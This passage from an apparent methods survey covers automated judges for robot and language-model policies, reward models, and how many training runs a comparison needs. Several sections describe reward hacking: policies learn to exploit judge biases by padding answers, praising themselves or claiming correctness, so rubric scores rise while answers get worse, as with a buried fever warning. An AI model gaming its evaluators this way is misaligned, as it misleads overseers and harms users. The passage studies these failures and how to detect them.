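Jangir and colleagues tested six robot policies in 70 simulated scenes rebuilt from real videos. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a quiz made 8,749 comparisons between the policies, and their ranking was identical to Gemini's. Two unrelated rankings of six policies would match exactly by chance about once in 720 times, so the match is good evidence that Gemini can rank them. But Gemini also received the positions of the objects, which are usually unknown on a real robot. Its scores matched human scores less closely when it had only the images.

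In scenes built from another set of recordings, a policy called Octo got a high score by slowly lowering its arm onto the workbench. It succeeded by accident because the target object was in the way, while policies that explored more failed. (An appendix describes Octo as the clear leader in these scenes, but the main text names another policy, RoboVLM.) The human ranking covers only the first set of scenes, so it doesn't show whether people would have scored the accident as highly. Moving the object and running Octo again would reveal that the success was accidental.

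An automated evaluation can even work without new robot runs. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, trained a video model to predict the results of a robot's actions. They took six policies from the RoboArena leaderboard, with 90 real sessions each, and gave the model the first image and the action sequence from each session. GPT-5 then judged from the generated videos whether each attempt had succeeded. The predicted success rates differed from the real ones by 2.4 percentage points on average. The only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one session.

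An average error of 2.4 points corresponds to 13 of the 540 sessions, but GPT-5 may have misjudged more than 13, because opposite mistakes cancel out. If it accepted ten of a policy's failures and rejected ten of its successes, the predicted success rate would be exactly right even though 20 of the 90 verdicts were wrong. The result supports using this method to compare policies, but not to decide whether a particular attempt succeeded.

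*Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (Jung and Na, 2026) used 32 *agent judges* to evaluate conversation. Each was a language model with an invented personality that chatted with the system under test and then rated it from 0 to 1. Forty-three people did the same. On the same task, ratings from a person and an agent differed by 0.188 on average, and ratings from two people by 0.201. An equivalence test supports the conclusion that agents differ from people about as much as people differ from each other. However, people differed from each other by about a fifth of the scale, so matching that level of agreement is a modest standard.

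A single agent's ratings had a reliability of only 0.29, where 1 would mean that they reflected nothing but real differences between tasks. Averaging k judges with individual reliability r gives

reliability of the average = k r / [1 + (k − 1) r]

which is 0.77 for 8 judges and 0.93 for 32. As with averaged reward networks, shared errors remain, and in the main experiment all 32 judges were the same model, Sonnet 4.6, with different instructions.

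A judge also needs to see the relevant behaviour. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluated characters in a life-simulation game on 32 criteria, such as how they handle conflict. A judge that only read recordings found enough evidence for a verdict in 56 per cent of cases, because many recordings contained no conflict. A judge that joined the game as a family member and provoked the necessary situations found enough evidence in 92 per cent. Its agreement with human labels was 70 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the judge that only read recordings.

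### Using a vision-language model as the reward

Providing a training reward is harder than ranking finished policies. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 episodes from real robots. Each model rated progress from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how far its ratings were from human-checked labels. No model did well on all the tasks.

Robot recordings mostly show successes, so a model trained on them gets little practice in recognising failure. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues created failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction it doesn't fulfil, or by cutting the video off early. Two models they trained on such data came first and fourth among the 22. A real robot trained with rewards from the larger model succeeded more often than one trained with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but rewards from people still worked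 better.

In simulation, they also found that training on more accurate reward models led to higher true success, with a correlation of 0.83. These reward models were all versions of one model at different stages of training, so the result is weak evidence about choosing between models of different origins, where Malik and colleagues found accuracy much less informative. Learned progress scores trained policies almost as well as the simulator's own success signal, while a learned yes-or-no verdict did clearly worse.

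### Why the training judge should not score the final policy

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

An automated judge might be biased towards long answers or answers that contain self-praise. Noise in its scores averages out over many answers, but bias doesn't, and a policy can learn to produce the kind of answer the judge is biased towards.

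Training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, including responses it overrates by mistake, so the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors. If the same judge gives the final score, those errors will inflate it. The final score should therefore come from people or from a judge that was not used in training.

The same applies to choosing which checkpoint of a policy to keep. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the training judge's score peaked at or just before the last checkpoint in all four main runs. In the runs with a weak judge, an independent panel's score peaked much earlier.

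Better instructions to the judge can close some loopholes. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that got high rubric scores by claiming to be correct. Scores fell when the researchers told the judge not to give credit for such claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it accepted. But they had to notice the trick before they could write this instruction, and the next policy may learn a different trick.

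Tu and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained their video model with a reward based on eight questions about physical plausibility, such as whether objects pass through each other. Trained on this reward alone, the model tended to generate plausible movements that contradicted the robot's actions, or scenes in which almost nothing moved and so little could look implausible. Adding a reward for following the actions largely solved the problem.

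### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics, with Doubao-mini as the judge. A model from another company, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the answers on two sets of criteria from the medical benchmark HealthBench:

| Criteria | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to each question, like those used in training | 26.6 | 32.1 |
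| Written by doctors and held out from training | 54.1 | 26.0 |

The same judge produced both rows, so they differ in direction because the criteria differ. After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was almost 11,000 characters long and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which is that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

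The study attributes the decline to adding up the criteria. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

They then grouped the same criteria and counted a group only if the answer met all of its criteria. In the fever example, grouping the first two criteria and the last two would leave answer A at 0.6 and reduce answer B to 0.4. Training on grouped criteria raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, and a rewritten version with explicit grounds for failing a group reached 36.8. Halving the maximum length of the answers gave only 27.1, so length was not the main cause. Even the best of these scores is far below the untrained model's 54.1.

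A better judge doesn't solve this problem either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, one policy trained with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then compared its medical answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent without it.

On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and less than 9 per cent depended on checking facts or avoiding unwanted content. Independent judges who always used the training rubric would have missed the decline.

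### How independent is a second judge?

A judge from the same family as the training judge may share its errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also scored its policies with Doubao-lite, which is from the training judge's family. On the doctors' criteria, scores fell by 8.2 points with Doubao-lite as the judge and by 28.1 with DeepSeek, so Doubao-lite detected the decline but greatly understated it.

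Judges of very different quality can also make the same kinds of mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* analysed 53,447 cases in which a training judge accepted a criterion that all three panel members rejected. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, produced about seven times as many of these cases as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was almost identical. The most common error was accepting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. Both models come from OpenAI, which may explain some of the similarity. The paper suggests instead that rubric checking is generally prone to these errors, in which case a judge from another company could make them too.

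Judges from different model families may disagree about which policy is better. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 1 per cent of the decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90 per cent. A study using only one of these judges would have reported a decisive result, but the winner would have depended on which judge it used. Human judgments on a sample of the pairs could settle which judge is right.

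A judge's independence also depends on whether it helped create the reward used in training. In the same study, DeepSeek wrote the regrouped rubrics and then scored the policies trained on them. The researchers checked for bias by having another model write the rubrics, which changed the score on the doctors' criteria by less than two points.

A small set of human labels can be used to test whether two judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge accepts 15 per cent of failed episodes. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same failure about 2 per cent of the time (0.15²). If they instead accept the same failure 12 per cent of the time, the second judge catches only a fifth of the failures that the first one missed.

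*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a warning sign that needs no second judge. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then measure how much less probable the policy finds these answers when the rubric is absent. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In each of the four main runs, this measure correlated at 0.91 or more with the panel's score and reached its best value within 100 training steps of when the panel's score did. It is useful for deciding when to stop training, but it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out because it relies on the rubric.

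### Correcting for the judge's errors

If people have measured how often a yes-or-no judge is wrong, its success rate can be corrected. Let a be the *false-accept rate*, the share of failed episodes that the judge accepts, and b the *false-reject rate*, the share of successful episodes that it rejects. The judge accepts most of the successes and some of the failures:

observed success = true success × (1 − b) + (1 − true success) × a

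Solving for true success gives

true success = (observed success − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose the judge accepts 70 per cent of a policy's episodes, and that it accepts a fraction a = 0.15 of failures and rejects a fraction b = 0.05 of successes. The true success rate is (0.70 − 0.15) / 0.80 = 69 per cent, so the errors almost cancel. Now suppose the policy was trained on this judge and learned to produce failures that look like successes, which raised a to 0.40. If the judge still accepts 70 per cent of episodes, the true success rate is (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 55 per cent.

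A policy with that true success rate would have scored only 59 per cent before the rise in *a*, so the observed rate could climb to 70 per cent during training without any real improvement. The error rates must therefore come from the trained policy's own behaviour. Rates from a public benchmark or an earlier version of the policy can be badly out of date.

People measure them by labelling a random sample of the policy's episodes without knowing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include enough failures to estimate a, and a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time produces only about 20 failures in 200 episodes. The judge is still useful because it can score thousands more episodes after people have labelled those 200.

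Comparing policies requires measuring the judge's error rates separately for each one. If a and b are the same for two policies, the judge ranks them correctly on average but shrinks the difference between them by a factor of 1 − a − b. If the error rates differ, the ranking can reverse. For example, the policy with an observed success rate of 70 per cent and a = 0.40 has a true rate of 55 per cent. A policy that never trained on the judge might have an observed rate of 65 per cent with a = 0.15 and b = 0.05, which corrects to 62.5 per cent.

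The formula also helps to explain why Doubao-lite measured such a small decline. With DeepSeek's verdicts taken as the truth, Doubao-lite wrongly accepted 27.5 per cent of all the doctors' criteria before training and about 45 per cent afterwards. DeepSeek rejected about 46 per cent of the criteria before training and 74 per cent afterwards, so Doubao-lite accepted about 60 per cent of the criteria that DeepSeek rejected both times (a ≈ 0.6). A similar calculation puts b at about 0.05, so 1 − a − b is about 0.35, and a fall of 28 points should look like one of about 10. Doubao-lite measured a fall of 8.2. These figures are rough, because the published scores average over questions instead of criteria, but they suggest that Doubao-lite was very lenient throughout and did not become more so. Its error rate may have stayed the same because it was not the training judge.

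If a judge's error rates a and b are fixed and sum to less than 1, its curve rises whenever true success rises. If two judges apply the same criteria to the same answers and one curve rises while the other falls, at least one judge's error rates must have changed. *Rubric Dropout* detects reward hacking by looking for this kind of divergence between the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family.

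Published error rates often use a different denominator from a, the share of failed criteria that the judge marks as met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists 10.3 per cent false positives and 6.8 per cent false negatives for GPT-4o-mini on medical criteria. These figures and the judge's 82.9 per cent agreement add up to 100 per cent, so they are shares of all criteria. If the answers actually failed half of the criteria, a would be about 0.21, twice the printed false positive rate.

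Ryu and colleagues report counts closer to what the formula requires. Their online judge identified 93 of 114 passes and 87 of 144 failures, so b is at most 0.18 and a at most 0.40. The true rates are probably lower, because "not enough evidence" counts as a mistake here. At those limits, 1 − a − b is 0.42, so a 5-point error in the observed rate becomes a 12-point error in the corrected one.

The correction can also give an impossible result. An observed success rate of 12 per cent with a = 0.15 and b = 0.05 corrects to −4 per cent, which means that chance affected the counts or that a no longer fits the policy. If the people who label the sample use the same incomplete rubric as the judge, the formula corrects the judge's mistakes in applying the rubric but not the rubric's omissions. Those people have to judge each answer as a whole to catch one that buries urgent advice under 10,000 characters.

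## How many runs does a comparison need?

Training the same method twice with the same settings gives different policies, and their true returns can be far apart. Comparing two methods therefore takes several runs of each. Counting runs is harder in preference learning than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because chance affects the reward model as well as the policy trained on it.

### Four layers of chance

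Chance enters in four places:

1. The comparisons. Another round of data collection would show different clips, perhaps to people who disagree with the first raters.
2. The reward model. Its starting weights are random, and so is the order in which it sees the data.
3. The policy. It also starts from random weights, and it tries out random actions.
4. The test episodes. The robot starts from a slightly different position each time.

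When policy and reward model train together, the first three mix, because the policy's behaviour determines which clips the raters see next.

Reward models with similar preference accuracy can still prefer different answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preferences. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. On dialogue data, accuracy at the largest model size averaged 69.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.6. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Disagreement grew once a policy had trained on one of them. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, so repeating only the fine-tuning understates how much reward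 models vary with the random seed.

Policies also vary between training runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a policy three times on each of two reward objectives and measured an effect it calls behavioural dependence. The effect was statistically significant within every run, but under one objective its sign changed between runs, with values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Testing a single run more thoroughly would not have revealed this. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the variation either. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran an Atari algorithm 100 times, then repeated the runs with the same seeds. The two sets of scores were barely correlated, because graphics processors don't calculate in exactly the same way each time.

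Small tests also add noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The noisiest test had 30 maths problems, so one more correct answer added about 3 points. *What Broke & Why* (Luv Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training language models, describes a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

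Running more test episodes reduces only the noise from differences between episodes. Suppose the true returns of Walker policies from different training runs have a standard deviation of 100, and the returns of one policy's episodes have a standard deviation of 60. With ten test episodes per policy, the measured returns of different policies have a standard deviation of √(100² + 60²/10) = 101.8. With 1,000 episodes, it is 100.0. Since a hundred times as many episodes barely reduces the standard deviation, a more precise average requires more training runs.

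### Fifty policies on ten reward models

Suppose an experimenter learns ten reward models and trains five policies on each, as McKinney and colleagues did on HalfCheetah. The quality of the reward model shifts the true return of all five of its policies together, with a standard deviation of 100. Policies that share a reward model differ from one another with a standard deviation of 50. The variance of the overall average is then

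100²/10 + 50²/50 = 1,000 + 50 = 1,050

and its square root, the standard error, is 32. Someone who treats the fifty policies as independent would calculate

(100² + 50²)/50 = 250

which gives a standard error of 16 and an interval half as wide as it should be. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) derives the same kind of formula for three nested levels. In this example, the fifty policies carry as much information as 12,500 / 1,050 ≈ 12 policies that each had their own reward model.

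Training 100 policies on each reward model instead of five would only reduce the standard error from 32.4 to 31.7. Using 25 reward models with two policies each would reduce it to 21, with the same fifty policies. Reward models can be expensive, though, especially if people supply the comparisons. For a fixed budget, the textbook formula for the best number of policies per reward model is

√(cost of a reward model / cost of a policy) × (policy spread / reward-model spread)

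If a reward model costs 16 times as much as a policy, this gives √16 × 50/100 = 2 policies per reward model.

To calculate an interval from the results themselves, one can use the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing ones. With nested runs it has to draw reward models first:

1. Draw ten reward models from the ten at random, putting each back after drawing it, so some appear twice and others not at all.
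2. For each one drawn, take the true returns of its five policies.
3. Average all fifty returns.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021), which released many copies of one language model for experiments of this kind, recommends keeping all the inner runs in step 2. Another version also redraws the five policies at random, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes as more conservative. In the example, both versions would give a standard error of about 31, so the choice hardly matters.

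Ignoring the nesting can change a conclusion. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) trained its models with five seeds and compared them on data from households. When the analysis averaged the seeds first and resampled only the households, the interval for one effect of +0.0037 ran from 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. When it resampled seeds too, the interval ran from −0.0031 to 0.0128, and the paper reports no effect. In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026), intervals that treated each test photo as a new photo for every seed were typically half as wide as the correct ones.

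The right level for resampling depends on the claim. If all ten reward models were trained on one set of comparisons, their spread leaves out the variation from collecting different comparisons, and the interval applies only to that set. A developer who has one finished reward model and wants to know how well new policies learn from it can treat those policies as independent.

### Summarising eight runs, one of them a collapse

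Suppose eight independent runs of method A have these normalised returns:

0.05, 0.84, 0.86, 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98

The mean of the eight runs is 0.81, which is lower than seven of them because one run scored 0.05. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the runs and averages the rest. Here it drops 0.05, 0.84, 0.96 and 0.98, which leaves (0.86 + 0.90 + 0.92 + 0.94) / 4 = 0.905.

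The interquartile mean's advantage is stability. Agarwal and colleagues ran several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then checked how much the kind of summary that papers publish would change with a different handful of runs. The interquartile mean needed far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement, and a few extreme scores didn't dominate it the way they can dominate a mean.

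But the interquartile mean would still be 0.905 if the collapsed run had scored 0.85 instead of 0.05, or if the second-worst run had collapsed too. These runs matter most to someone who wants to know whether a learned reward is safe to optimise, because an exploit that appears in one of eight runs may appear again in use. The average of the worst quarter, (0.05 + 0.84) / 2 = 0.445, reveals the collapse. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this statistic for measuring progress on hard tasks. For reward hacking, it should be calculated separately for each task, because otherwise runs on the hardest task will fill the bottom quarter and hide a collapse on an easy one.

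Now suppose method B scores 0.80, 0.80, 0.81, 0.81, 0.82, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.83. The usual summaries disagree about which method is better:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.806 | 0.815 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.905 | 0.815 |
| Mean of the worst quarter | 0.445 | 0.800 |
| Runs above 0.5 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Runs above 0.9 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The last two rows are points on a *performance profile*, which plots the share of runs that score above each threshold. A's curve drops to 7/8 just above 0.05 because of the collapsed run, then stays flat until 0.84. B's curve stays at 1 until 0.80 and then falls steeply to zero, so the two curves cross. The profile shows every run, so it is the best single plot for a small experiment.

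The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a random run of A beats a random run of B:

P(A > B) = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of pairs

Seven of A's eight runs beat all eight of B's, so the probability that a randomly chosen run of A beats a randomly chosen run of B is 56/64 = 0.875. This number ignores the size of each win or loss, and A's remaining run loses by about 0.77. With several tasks, one calculates the probability for each task and averages the results. When Agarwal and colleagues applied this measure to published results on a set of 16 games, many claimed improvements had a probability of only 50 to 70 per cent.

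All these numbers need intervals. Bootstrapping A's eight runs gives an interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.94 for the mean, with no collapse in about a third of the resamples and three in some. Even for the interquartile mean, the interval reaches down to about 0.67, which suggests a problem that the interquartile mean alone doesn't show. With several tasks, the bootstrap draws runs separately within each task. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends tolerance intervals. These cover a stated share of individual runs rather than the average, so unlike confidence intervals, they don't shrink to nothing as runs accumulate.

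A small experiment can miss occasional reward hacking. If one run in 20 ends in reward hacking, the chance of seeing no cases is 77 per cent with five runs and 60 per cent with ten. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case requires 59 runs. If ten runs show no reward hacking, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### The reference policy is uncertain too

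A normalised return is a policy's return divided by the reference policy's return, which also comes from a few noisy runs. Suppose the preference-trained policies average 810 with a standard error of 30, and the reference policies average 900 with a standard error of 45. The normalised return is 0.90. If we treat 900 as exact, the standard error is 30/900 = 0.033 and the interval runs from 0.83 to 0.97, so the preference learner seems to fall short of the reference.

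With both errors, the standard error is approximately

0.90 × √((30/810)² + (45/900)²) = 0.056

and the interval runs from 0.79 to 1.01. These runs can't rule out that the two methods are equally good. To get such an interval by bootstrap, one redraws the reference runs as well as the preference-trained ones and calculates a new ratio each time. For a score anchored at a random policy, the random returns belong in the resampling too, but they usually add little, because a random policy needs no training and thousands of its episodes cost almost nothing.

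When several methods share one reference, an error in that reference raises or lowers all their scores together. Their order on a single task stays the same, but the error affects any claim that one of them scored above 1. D4RL scores don't have this problem, because their expert score is a fixed constant.

### Choosing a checkpoint by true return

A preference learner isn't supposed to use the true reward. But if the experimenter trains it with ten learning rates and keeps the one with the highest true return, the true reward has influenced the result. Choosing a checkpoint or seed by true return has the same effect. The experimenter can make these choices by true return for the reference policy, because that policy is trained on the true reward.

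Here is an invented run on Walker with overoptimization. The reference policy scores 900.

| Training steps | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 | 400 |
| 200,000 | 350 | 640 |
| 300,000 | 480 | 780 |
| 400,000 | 590 | 720 |
| 500,000 | 680 | 560 |
| 600,000 | 750 | 430 |

The final checkpoint, which also has the highest learned return, has a normalised return of 0.48. Picking the checkpoint with the highest true return gives 0.87. If the experimenter had decided before training to stop every method at 400,000 steps, the score would be 0.80.

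Only someone with access to the true reward can reliably get 0.87. Without that access, a user who trains for as long as the learned return keeps rising should expect 0.48. The fixed budget is a fair rule if it came from other tasks or earlier runs, but not if the experimenter picked 400,000 after looking at this table. Both the final and the best score are worth publishing, because the gap between them measures how much the result depends on knowing when to stop.

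Selecting the best of several scores also favors lucky ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that the reported scores for CURL were the best of ten evaluations during training. When they scored an older algorithm, DER, in the same way, it scored far higher than CURL. For another method, SUNRISE, the best of eight configurations had been chosen separately for each game. They imitated this with DER by "tuning" a setting that had no effect, and this alone accounted for much of SUNRISE's lead. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes removes the part of the bias that comes from lucky episodes, but the checkpoint was still chosen using the true reward.

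Reporting the best seed is the most extreme case. With normally distributed scores, the best of five runs is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.9 above. If a real user would train several policies and keep the best, Agarwal and colleagues argue that this whole procedure is the method under test, so its result counts as one run and the experimenter has to repeat the procedure. In preference learning, the user would also need a way to recognise the best policy without the true reward.

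Research on offline learning has the same difficulty. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes the practice of choosing settings by running policies in the environment when the methods are meant to learn only from recorded data. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) notes that most papers simply report the best settings. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) makes the number of policies one may try out part of the evaluation.

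Preference learners can also use a limited number of true judgments, and even a small number helps a lot in choosing a checkpoint. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took nine checkpoints from each of 39 runs and tried to pick the one with the highest gold accuracy in each run. Choosing by the proxy score alone gave a checkpoint that was on average 12.9 percentage points worse than the best. With 64 verified answers, about seven per checkpoint, a method that used them to correct the proxy scores reduced the gap to 2.8 points. With 256 answers, the gap was 1.5 points. A preference learner that selects its checkpoint this way uses information it could really have, provided the study counts those answers as part of its feedback.

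### How many runs are enough?

The answer depends mostly on how large the difference is compared with the spread between runs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent level, each method needs about

n = 16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference)²

If Walker runs have a standard deviation of 100, detecting a difference of 100 takes 16 runs per method, and detecting a difference of 50 takes 64. The formula slightly underestimates n when n is very small. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a language model with 35 billion parameters, estimates that it would have needed about 11 seeds per method to confirm its largest effect (6.3 percentage points) and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points.

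The standard deviation is hard to estimate from a few runs. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms 20 times on each of eight simulated robot tasks. The half-width of the 95 per cent interval averaged 90 per cent of the mean with two runs, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three happened to give similar results. Three similar results are therefore weak evidence that a method is stable.

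Bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow when there are few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that about ten runs per game were enough for a summary score over 26 games, but the mean score on a single game needed at least 20 to 30. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) put the minimum at 50 to 100 runs per environment when all environments count equally. Their test was stricter because it required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once. They conclude that rigorous benchmarking often takes too much compute, and that researchers should rely more on controlled experiments that explain why a method works.

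Claiming that a preference-trained policy *matches* its reference takes even more care, because two runs of each will rarely show a significant difference, whether or not one exists. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend choosing a margin in advance and claiming equivalence only if the 90 per cent interval for the difference lies entirely within it. In their case study of two image-model training methods, two runs of each would have passed this test about 3 per cent of the time. Even if the methods were identical, an 80 per cent chance of passing would have required 12 runs of each. On Walker, with a margin of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, the same chance requires about 17 runs of each policy.

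Recent guidance is stricter than practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) treats each training seed as one unit of evidence and the test prompts as repeated measurements of that seed. It also requires researchers to choose settings and stopping rules without seeing the final results.

Papers on simulated control often use five or ten seeds. *CIG* (2026) used five and reported interquartile means with bootstrap intervals, which it describes as the community's accepted practice. Language-model papers often use fewer because each run costs more. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used two seeds for one of its policies, which was trained partly with a reward model, and reported only one in the main table. The two seeds' scores differed by up to 4.0 points on one benchmark and at most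 2.1 on the others. *SD-Search* (2026) used five seeds but declined to claim statistical significance.

Papers also differ in how they select checkpoints. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports each method's results at the checkpoint with the best average on the benchmarks in its results table. For one model on maths, that was step 260 for the leading method and step 440 for a baseline. An appendix gives the averages under two other selection rules, so readers can check whether the ranking of methods depends on the rule.

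Three runs can be enough when the effect is large. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent with three seeds per method and tested only the final checkpoints. On tasks like those in training, the baseline succeeded 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 per cent of the time, and the new method averaged 20.8 points more. On unfamiliar tasks the lead was 5.0 points, and every run of the new method still beat every run of the baseline. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance in one experiment out of 20. The 20.8-point lead is convincing mainly because it is so much larger than the standard deviation of the baseline runs, which was 1.0 point. However, all the runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so they don't show how much the result would change with a different one.
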